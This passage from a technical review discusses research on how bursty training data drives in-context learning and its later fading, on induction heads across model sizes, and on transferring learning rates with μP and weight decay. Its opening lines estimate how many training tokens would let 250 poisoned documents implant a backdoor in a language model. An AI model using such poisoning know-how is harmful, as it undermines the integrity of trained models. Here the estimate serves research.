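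For a 600-million-parameter model, 250 documents would reach the threshold at roughly 240 to 480 billion training tokens, or 400 to 800 tokens per parameter. The longest run at that size used 40 tokens per parameter, while many released models below 1 billion parameters train on thousands. This estimate is rough, because a backdoor is simpler than a biography and may well have a lower threshold. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would test the estimate with less than a tenth of the computation of one 13-billion-parameter run.

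## Bursty training data and in-context learning that fades

A backdoor that takes 250 documents to implant in a short training run might take more in a very long one, but nobody has checked. Researchers did run the longer experiment for in-context learning, and they found that the ability emerged and then faded.

In-context learning, or picking up a new task from examples in the prompt, attracted attention in 2020, when GPT-3 proved capable of it despite being trained only to predict text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) argued that this ability comes partly from the training data. Text has statistical properties that make the context useful for prediction, and these properties don't depend on parameter count. Their evidence came from a transformer with about 830,000 parameters. In *The Transient Nature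 of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model for up to 100 times as long and found that in-context learning faded.

### Rare items that come in clusters

Text is bursty: words appear in clusters. A surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then appear twenty times in one. Word frequencies also roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which an item's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^s. The exponent s sets the skew and is about 1 for natural languages. With 12,800 items and an exponent of 1, the ten most common items make up 29% of the data, while the item ranked 10,000th appears about once in 100,000 draws. With an exponent of 2, the top ten make up 94%.

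A model can store facts about common items in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. This doesn't work well for rare items because the model sees them too seldom. But if rare items come in bursts, an earlier mention in the same passage helps predict the next one, so a model that uses the context will have a lower loss.

To test this, Chan and colleagues trained models on sequences of eight labeled images followed by a ninth, whose label the model had to predict. The images came from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. In bursty sequences, three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth. Three others showed a second character, so the model couldn't succeed by copying the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were random. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so a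 model could solve a bursty sequence either by copying the label from a matching image or by remembering the character's label.

Two tests separated these strategies. The test of in-context learning used prompts with four drawings each of two characters that the model had never seen. The labels 0 and 1 were assigned to the characters at random, so chance accuracy was 50%. The test of in-weights learning used familiar characters, but the prompt contained no match for the last image, and chance accuracy was usually 1 in 1,600.

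As the share of bursty sequences rose, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of rare characters. It also improved when drawings of the same character varied more, because the variation made the labels harder to memorize.

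In-context learning was already strong when all 12,800 characters were equally common, and it weakened as the Zipfian distribution became more skewed. The skew produced in-weights learning of the ten most common characters. At an exponent of 1, the model had both abilities, as large language models do.

Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never learned in context when trained on the same data, even after a search over learning rates.

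### A hundred times more training

Chan and colleagues stopped training at 500,000 steps. They had already noticed that in-context learning could decline when few sequences were bursty, which isn't surprising, because the context doesn't help with the other sequences. They saw no decline with highly bursty data.

Singh and colleagues made every sequence bursty, so that in-context learning alone could solve the training task, and trained the models for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked some time after step 500,000, then gradually disappeared as in-weights learning slowly improved. The loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed this decline.

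The model almost never saw the same sequence twice, because there are about 10^27 possible sequences, but it saw the same images many times. With 32 sequences per step and 32,000 images, the model had to label each image about 500 times in the first 500,000 steps, and would have to label it about 50,000 times in 50 million steps. A longer run may therefore let a model memorize items that it sees too rarely in a short one.

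Singh and colleagues then varied the model and the data:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Fading |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as fast |
| Longer list of numbers per token (width) | Higher | Slower |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings of each character (10 to 20) | Higher | Faster |
| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Slower |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | No in-context learning | – |

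They also replaced the images with word vectors from Meta's LLaMA models. In-context learning was weaker and depended on the random starting weights, but whenever it appeared, it later faded.

Only L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, seemed to stop the fading. With a moderate penalty, in-context learning stayed stable through the end of training, and in-weights learning faded instead. With a stronger penalty, in-context learning faded again. Whether in-context learning lasts can therefore depend on a hyperparameter as well as on the data, though each of these experiments used only two random seeds.

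### Why one strategy replaces the other

Singh and colleagues found that wider models did better on data that required in-weights learning, but not consistently better on data that required in-context learning. So width probably slows the fading by reducing competition for space inside the model, not by making in-context learning itself stronger.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a two-layer model and found that its final strategy was a hybrid. The model memorizes which label goes with each character, but uses this only to choose among the labels in the prompt. Suppose that character X had label 24 throughout training and Y had label 25, but a prompt swaps the two. Early in training, the model follows the prompt and answers 25 for X. Late in training, it answers 24, the label it memorized,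 but if 24 appears nowhere in the prompt, it does little better than guessing.

The two strategies also share parts. The second layer, which copies a label from the prompt, hardly changes during the switch. The first layer changes from linking each label to the image before it to having each position attend to itself. This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all, even though the hybrid strategy later replaces it. A model trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a model that had ended up with the hybrid strategy.

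A second group of explanations treats the change as a trade-off between fit and complexity. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, a 2024 paper, the strategy that fits the training data better is also more complex, so the model learns it slowly. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this idea into a formula. Their models trained on a fixed set of tasks and could either memorize the set or learn a general method that also works on new tasks. The formula gives the relative weight of the two strategies after t training steps:

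log(memorizing / generalizing) = γ × t^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorizing, ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity, and γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behavior. Early on, the complexity penalty dominates and the model generalizes. The first term grows with training, so memorizing takes over at

t = (ΔC / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would make generalization last four times as long. More varied tasks raise this ratio because there is more to memorize and memorizing it helps less. With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the models' outputs very closely in three kinds of task.

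Parameter count isn't in the formula, but it affects ΔC. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the models' MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, the complexity penalty shrank and the models memorized more. Singh and colleagues found the opposite in 2023 when they widened the list of numbers that passes between layers. The two results are compatible if MLP layers hold most of the memorized information, which would fit another result from the 2023 experiments, that penalizing large weights in those layers alone reduced the fading. A claim about "wider models" would therefore be ambiguous here unless it specified which part was widened, even if it gave the exact number of parameters.

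Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a small transformer on sequences each generated from one of K Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They found two thresholds in K. Below the first, the model memorizes the training chains without first generalizing to new ones. Between the two, it generalizes first and memorizes later. Above the second, it appears to generalize indefinitely. Just below the second threshold, K2, generalization lasts for a time roughly proportional to 1/(K2 − K)², so halving the distance to K2 makes it last about four times as long.

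The first threshold depends on which circuit forms faster, and the second on how much the model can store. A larger model should therefore have a higher second threshold, so data varied enough to protect in-context learning in a small model might not protect it in a large one. Gibson and colleagues didn't train large models to check this. It is also hard to tell whether in-context learning lasts indefinitely or only for a very long time. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even with highly varied tasks, though their formula allows the time this takes to approach infinity.

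### Burstiness or exact repetition

Burstiness may not be quite the right statistic. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) repeated the bursty setup with three collections of more realistic images, including CIFAR-100, and got no in-context learning. In-context learning appeared once the prompt contained exact copies of the image to be labeled. On Omniglot, a single copy was enough, and in-context learning also faded less. Their explanation is that the model has to learn two skills together, finding a matching image and linking that image to its label. Each skill is useless without the other, and an exact copy makes the matching trivial.

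Singh and colleagues found a similar result in 2025 when they analyzed the two strategies. When the matching image was an exact copy, in-context learning persisted in their two-layer model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning was weakest when each character had only one drawing. Every match was then exact, but a single drawing per character is also easy to memorize. In the later experiments, each character still had many drawings, so exact copies made the context easier to use without making memorization any easier. Ordinary text is full of repeated words and phrases, which may partly explain why in-context learning is so durable in language models.

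In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested how repetition affects the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern and are often credited with in-context learning. They used artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of real text. Whether the heads formed depended on how often a token reappeared in the same context and how often the same token followed it again. If the same token followed 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often tokens reappeared. If 10% of tokens were reappearances, the heads formed whenever the same token followed at least 30% of the time. A Zipfian distribution made a difference only near the boundary between forming and not forming. Repetition therefore looks like the more basic cause, at least for induction heads.

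### Evidence from models trained on text

None of these experiments shows whether in-context learning fades in an ordinary language model. The closest test is in *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024), which studied public models trained on books and Wikipedia. The researchers replaced the noun and adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors, leaving only the context to distinguish them. They then checked whether a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell which was which. Accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. The same pattern appeared in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

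With real words, the benefit of context shrank more slowly, especially for rare words. Part of that decline may have occurred because the models had learned more about the words themselves and needed context less. The result for random vectors is clearer but narrower, since recognizing a noun is very different from learning a new task from examples. L2 regularization, the remedy from 2023, did not prevent this kind of fading in the artificial language that Anand and colleagues also tested, but resetting the word vectors every 1,000 steps did.

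*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also provides a hint from a commercial model, reporting that fine-tuning Google's Gemini Nano to memorize certain data can reduce its in-context learning. But the memorization was deliberate and came after pretraining, and heavily trained models such as Llama 3 8B still learn from examples in their prompts.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the many rare words in text, and the weight penalties developers commonly use, have kept in-context learning from fading in language models. Fresh text probably helps too. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* argues that examples of a rare class encourage in-context learning only until the model has seen enough of them to memorize the class. New text keeps introducing names and facts the model has never seen, which the singleton rate measures, so the context stays useful.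 A developer who ran out of new text and repeated the old text many times would lose some of that protection.

### What "the same duration" means

If a strategy can appear and then fade, comparing a small model with a large one requires matching the length of training as carefully as everything else. But there are several ways to do this, and they disagree enormously. Suppose a researcher trains a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, using batches of 500,000 tokens, and wants to train a 10-billion-parameter model, with batches of 2 million tokens, for "the same" duration:

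| What the researcher matches | Tokens for the large model | Steps | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss reached | 0.4 billion | 200 | 0.04 |
| Tokens | 2 billion | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Steps | 8 billion | 4,000 | 0.8 |
| Tokens per parameter | 200 billion | 100,000 | 20 |

The first row uses the corrected Chinchilla loss law, which is unlikely to be accurate for such a short run. This hardly matters, because the longest version has about 500 times as many tokens as the shortest.

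The right choice depends on the mechanism. Memorization depends on the number of exposures per item and the model's capacity, so for fading, these are better guides than the number of steps. Loss measures how much a model has learned, but models matched on loss can use different strategies, especially when both strategies solve the task.

Sometimes no simple measure, such as training steps or tokens, predicts when a mechanism will appear. Aoyama and colleagues found that doubling the batch size made induction heads appear after about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. They could predict the timing only from a formula that combined batch size with context length. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, so if larger models are trained with larger batches, the difference in batch size alone could make model size appear to affect the timing.

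Even well-known public models differ greatly in how long they were trained. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) found that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model got better at absorbing new facts until about 15% of the way through its training data, and then got worse. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on a tenth as many tokens, so its training ended before the decline would have begun. A researcher who compared the finished models could mistake the effect of training length for a difference in architecture.

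The safest approach is to test both models at many points during training and compare their full in-context learning curves. If the small model's in-context learning has peaked while the large model's is still rising, both may be going through the same rise and fall at different speeds.

### How much the data decides

Burstiness and repetition in the training data largely determine which strategies can work. If the context never contains anything relevant, using it doesn't help, and memorizing labels is useless when they change from one sequence to the next. This is true at any model size. When both strategies work, training length and model capacity strongly influence which one a researcher sees.

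The data still affects which strategy a model ends up using. Exact copies made in-context learning persist, and enough variety seems to make a model unable to memorize. But how much variety is enough depends on the model's capacity, much as the frequency needed to learn a rare fact did.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that training a model to predict text from mixed sources necessarily produces in-context learning. This can be reconciled with fading because their argument concerns text that resembles the training data. A model that has memorized every Markov chain in Gibson and colleagues' experiment still uses the context to identify which chain generated it, but can no longer handle a new chain.

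So the small-model experiments give good reason to expect that context will be useful to a large model trained on bursty, repetitive text, but much weaker reason to expect that the model will still learn new tasks from a prompt at the end of training. If Chan and colleagues had trained on the same data for 50 million steps and tested only the finished model, they could have concluded that burstiness doesn't produce in-context learning at all.

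## Induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning

Bursty, repetitive text makes the context useful to a transformer, but that doesn't explain how the transformer uses it. The best-known explanation is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Researchers worked out how induction heads operate in two-layer transformers, then proposed that these heads produce most in-context learning in models of any size. Large models do have induction heads, but the heads probably don't account for most of a large model's ability to learn a task from examples.

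### How the circuit works

An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes three lists of numbers from the token's current representation: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each earlier position and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's representation. If one earlier key matches much better than the rest, the head in effect copies information from that token. All the heads in a layer receive the same input, so no head can use the output of another head in the same layer.

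Suppose a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later another "Mrs". Writing the two tokens as A and B, the sequence is A B … A, and the circuit predicts B:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at B attends to A. It adds a record to B's representation that the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A produces a query that matches any position whose preceding token was A.
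3. The key at B matches, so the head attends to B.
4. The head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the probability that the model predicts B next.

These steps work for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, but the prediction can still be wrong. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found an example in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, using the opening of *Harry Potter*. Models that had just acquired the circuit got better at completing the name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

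The circuit needs two layers because, in the first layer, the key at B can reflect only B itself and its position. A previous-token head must first add the information that B followed A, and the induction head can read that information only in a later layer. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the same task, while two layers with one head each are enough. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the size of a one-layer transformer must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to circuits that match the last several tokens instead of only one.

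The circuit therefore requires at least two layers, however many parameters the network has. Even a tiny two-layer network can have it.

### The original evidence

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior. They showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice and looked for heads that attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's probability. To measure in-context learning, they subtracted the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. They studied 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers and a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

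In models with more than one layer, the score jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A score of 0.4 means that the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed during the same period, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

The timing could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, so the two-layer minimum applies only to the standard architecture. Two-layer models developed it sooner than before. The researchers also disabled individual heads in the small models and found that, in those without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came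 from induction heads.

They had no such ablations for the larger series, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

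"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls the inference from small models to large ones an analogy and advises caution about it. The paper supports the inference with measurements that all looked alike at every model size, so if the mechanism changed, it was hard to see where. But it also notes that the mechanism could plausibly change, because larger models have more heads and could have other circuits that together matter more than induction.

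The in-context learning score, which is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, was about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. This is odd because larger models are generally much better at learning tasks from a prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction cancels most of it. The score can still be used to detect when the circuit forms, but its similarity across model sizes is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

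The overall argument combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Models of every size contain induction heads.
- The heads perform the same computation at every size.
- The heads account for in-context learning at every size.

### Do models of every size contain the circuit?

There is good evidence that induction heads form in models of different sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In most of them, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scored every head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and the induction scores were similar across sizes. This is to be expected, since two heads are enough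 to build the circuit and copying helps a model predict ordinary text.

### Do they compute the same thing?

A behavioral test can't settle this, because different circuits can produce the same behavior. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 performs induction in another way. An earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. The models in their own study couldn't do this because of how they handled position, so the difference comes from design, not size.

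Heads in larger models can do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the test for induction also attended to the matching word in another language during translation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every example sum is one too high. In several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it found a circuit that is laid out like the induction circuit but passes along the operation "add one" instead of a token.

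Tigges and colleagues provide the best evidence for consistency. In their main task, a model must complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the circuit for this task, induction heads and similar heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, a second group of heads passes this on, and name-mover heads attend to the other name and copy it.

The heads that filled these roles changed during training, but the algorithm persisted. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while performance stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each stage of the algorithm contributed. The scores stayed stable and were generally above 50%, both over training and in models up to 2.8 billion parameters.

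However, larger models used more components for the same task, and the smallest model that learned the task lacked one type of head that the others used. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do, and nearly all the models ended up about equally good at them. They acknowledge that a task only large models can do might involve algorithms that small models can't run.

Circuits are hard to compare across model sizes because the algorithms that find them are unreliable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a five-token pattern. They varied whether the tokens were rare or common in the training data, and ran the search three times for each condition.

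The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but the differences mattered little, because connections found in only one frequency range's circuit raised accuracy on the other ranges by 81–97% as much as on their own. The connections shared by all the circuits disproportionately involved previous-token and induction heads. In every model but the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

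Repeated searches also gave less consistent results in larger models. Across three searches of the same model and frequency range, 68–73% of connections appeared every time at 70 million parameters, but only 21–27% did at 1.4 billion. The circuits still worked equally well. A researcher comparing circuit diagrams could easily mistake the greater variation in larger models' search results for greater variation in the mechanism itself.

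Differences between models accounted for 92.3% of the variation in how well circuits performed, and token frequency for 3.4%. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the models differed mainly because the smallest one is bad at the task, rather than because of size itself. Its accuracy was 30–67%, against at least 93% for the others. The 160-million and 1-billion-parameter models gave similar results. They have about the same number of possible connections, since the larger one has wider layers but fewer heads.

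How concentrated a circuit is may depend more on a model's architecture than on its size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, a small single-author study, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads one at a time until a model had lost 80% of its ability to continue a repeated pattern. In Pythia, each head has its own keys and values, while in Qwen2.5, groups of heads share them. The last column below is the number of heads removed divided by the model's total number of heads.

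| Model | Heads | Removals needed | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 22 | 5.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 28 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 6 | 0.8% |

Venkatesh concludes that the Pythia circuit spreads out as the model grows, but it shrinks by half as a share of all heads. The gap between the families is large either way. In these Qwen models, though, six or seven heads share each set of values, and disabling a set affects all of them, so one removal may have the effect of several. The families also differ, as Venkatesh points out, in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so the study can't show that attention design alone causes the gap.

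Venkatesh's study also found no working induction circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, although Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the model could copy almost perfectly. Venkatesh's test gave the model one matching token, while theirs gave it five, so the model probably has the circuit but needs a longer match.

Models of similar size can solve the same task with different heads. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ran four tasks on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. The table shows how removing each type of head changed accuracy, in percentage points, on sentences like the one about John and Mary.

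| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Removing previous-token heads ruined Pythia's performance but improved that of the other two models. Size can't explain this, so the cause must be training data, architecture or chance. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main heads with effects of the same size. That is a strict standard, and previous-token heads were still the most important type in five of the 12.

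Xu's result for Pythia also seems to conflict with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that name-mover heads are central to the same task in the same model family. Removing the name movers alone slightly improved performance, but removing them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name cut accuracy by 53 points. Pythia apparently has more than one way to reach the answer, so a head's importance depends on which other heads the researcher removes.

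The evidence suggests that models of different sizes within one family use similar computations on simple tasks, but it doesn't justify assuming that a circuit found in one family will do the same job in another, even at the same size.

### Do induction heads account for in-context learning?

A prompt might list "hot: cold" and "tall: short", then end with "fast:". The answer, "slow", appears nowhere in the prompt, so copying an earlier token can't produce it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry information about the task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts with correct examples, then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer reveal the task. They inserted one head's average output at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

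A small number of heads had large effects. The sum of their average outputs for a task is called a function vector. Adding it to a prompt with no examples raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These percentages are averages over six tasks and include only questions the models could answer when given ten examples.

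Yin and Steinhardt compared these function vector heads with induction heads. They disabled up to 20% of a model's heads by replacing each one's output with its average, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function vector heads lowered performance more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads still lowered performance more than disabling random heads.

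However, the two types overlap. Few heads rank in the top 2% for both, but a typical function vector head scores higher on induction than 90–95% of heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment but left the top 2% of function vector heads in place. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones.

Protecting the overlapping heads might guarantee this result, because heads that do both jobs may be the most important induction heads. However, Yin and Steinhardt also ran the reverse test, and accuracy still fell a lot when they removed function vector heads while protecting the top induction heads.

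Yin and Steinhardt reach a different conclusion from Olsson and colleagues for three reasons, only one of which is model size. They consider the choice of metric the most important. On the older metric, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Repeating the original measurement on a model with 7 billion parameters would therefore have given some support to the original claim.

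The correlation between the two types of head also leads researchers to blame the loss of induction heads for damage that comes from losing function vector heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a study by Crosbie and Shutova in which induction heads mattered far more than random ones. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to the overlap between the two types.

The remaining cause is size. At 70 million parameters, removing induction heads had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy to removing function vector heads, and the gap widened in larger models. Function vector scores were very low in the smallest model, possibly because it is too small for function vector heads to form. But the models differ in more than parameter count. Between the 70-million and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, training tokens per parameter fell from about 4,300 to 43, and the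 number of layers rose from 6 to 32. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so applying the trend to models with hundreds of billions would require another extrapolation.

Training length may also have misled Olsson and colleagues. In Pythia, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens). Olsson and colleagues ran their ablations on small models trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens. If those models developed on a similar schedule, the decisive ablations took place before function vector heads would have formed.

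Many function vector heads began as induction heads, but no function vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism. Two later experiments changed how much copying models did during training, and neither suggests that more induction leads to better learning from examples.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) excluded from the loss every token that an induction circuit could have predicted. Its models developed fewer and weaker induction heads but still learned tasks whose answers weren't in the prompt. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead encouraged induction by mixing repeated strings of random tokens into the early training of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, while keeping total computation the same. Induction heads became more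 active, but scores on standard few-shot benchmarks barely changed. On simple tasks like those of Todd and colleagues, the best 1-billion-parameter model was the one trained only on ordinary text.

Sabry and Belz also found that removing the strongest induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, and that it did the most damage in the models trained only on ordinary text. Overlap with function vector heads could explain the damage. But comparing their models shows that a circuit can become more active without the model relying on it more.

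Models still depend heavily on induction heads when the task is to continue a pattern in the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing these heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing random heads had little effect on any of the three models.

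Models of the same size can also differ in how much they rely on induction heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained two 36-layer models with 3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One had all its layers from the start, while the other began with four and grew by duplicating blocks of layers, including the induction heads that had already formed. Removing induction heads hurt the grown model more, both on few-shot tasks and in predicting late tokens. Since the finished models had the same size and training data, the difference must come from how they were built. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning at every size therefore shouldn't be replaced with a rule that they stop mattering above 1 billion parameters.

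## Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

Induction heads exist in models of every size but probably don't explain most of what large models learn from examples. Conversely, a prediction about large models can come true for a different reason from the one researchers gave, as happened with the learning rate. A learning rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low makes the model learn slowly. Trying many values on a very large model costs too much, so researchers want to find the best value in a small network and reuse it.

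Copying a small network's best learning rate unchanged to a large one usually fails. In experiments in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 to 8,192. The narrowest network's best rate worked very badly in the widest one.

*Tensor Programs V* proposes to fix this with the maximal update parameterization, or μP, a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings to a network's width. Researchers tune a base learning rate in a narrow network, and the rules convert it for a wide one. The paper's team tuned settings on a 40-million-parameter model, used them to train a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and beat the published results for that model. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as the pretraining. Many open language models have since used versions of μP.

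### Why width matters

In a layer of width C, each output is a sum of C inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √C. A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the resulting changes to the terms add up, and their sum can grow in proportion to C.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, express this as an equation:

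relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative weight update

The relative weight update is the size of one step's change to the weights, divided by the size of the weights. Alignment measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the update or the existing weights point in the same direction as the layer's inputs. The alignment ratio is the update's alignment divided by the existing weights' alignment.

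In a network of width C, random weights have an alignment of about 1/√C. μP assumes that the alignment of the update doesn't depend on width, so the ratio of update alignment to weight alignment grows as √C. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, and each weight starts at a size of about 1/√C, so the relative weight update is proportional to η√C. The relative change in output is proportional to the product of the alignment ratio and the relative weight update, which is ηC. The learning rate must therefore fall as 1/C to keep that change the same at every width.

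In a network four times as wide, the alignment ratio doubles. At the same learning rate, the relative weight update also doubles, so each step changes the output four times as much. Dividing the learning rate by four makes the relative weight update half what it was in the narrow network, which cancels the doubled alignment ratio.

### The assumption fails early in training

Kosson and colleagues tested this on language models with the same design as Meta's LLaMA, at widths from 128 to 2,048. The widest model had about 1 billion parameters. If μP's assumption were right, the alignment ratio would be about 11 in the narrowest model and 45 in the widest. The measured ratio initially depended on width as predicted, but it quickly fell to about 1 at both widths and stayed there for most of training.

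One cause is the batch size. When a training step uses B tokens, the change in a layer's output for any one token is the sum of that token's own contribution and interference from the others. If the tokens' gradients are unrelated, the interference is about √(B/C) times as large as the token's own contribution, where C is the layer's width. These models used about a million tokens per batch, so at a width of 2,048 the interference would be about 23 times as large. The update's alignment then falls with width, as the alignment of random weights does. Early in training, the tokens' gradients are mostly similar, which keeps the alignment high, but this similarity fades.

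μP's derivation lets the width grow without limit while other quantities stay fixed, so it assumes that C is much larger than B. Real training is nowhere near that limit. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the batch size was roughly 300 to 500 times the width at every model size.

### Weight decay does the later work

μP nevertheless works well in practice, provided that researchers combine it with the right kind of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In the standard version, the step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay setting, so lowering the learning rate also weakens the decay. Independent weight decay multiplies them by 1 − λ, so the learning rate has no effect on it. In the notation of the standard version, when the width grows by a factor of m, the two approaches are:

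- Standard: η becomes η/m, and λ stays the same.
- Independent: η becomes η/m, and λ becomes mλ.

The choice between standard and independent weight decay matters because the weights eventually reach an equilibrium. Each step adds about η² to the average squared weight, while decay removes about 2ηλ times that average. The two balance when a typical weight is about √(η/2λ), so the relative weight update settles at about √(2ηλ), which depends only on the product ηλ. Standard weight decay divides this product by m, while independent weight decay leaves it unchanged.

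The table shows the effect in a network four times as wide, with the narrow network's values set to 1.

| Stage and settings | Alignment ratio | Relative weight update | Relative change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
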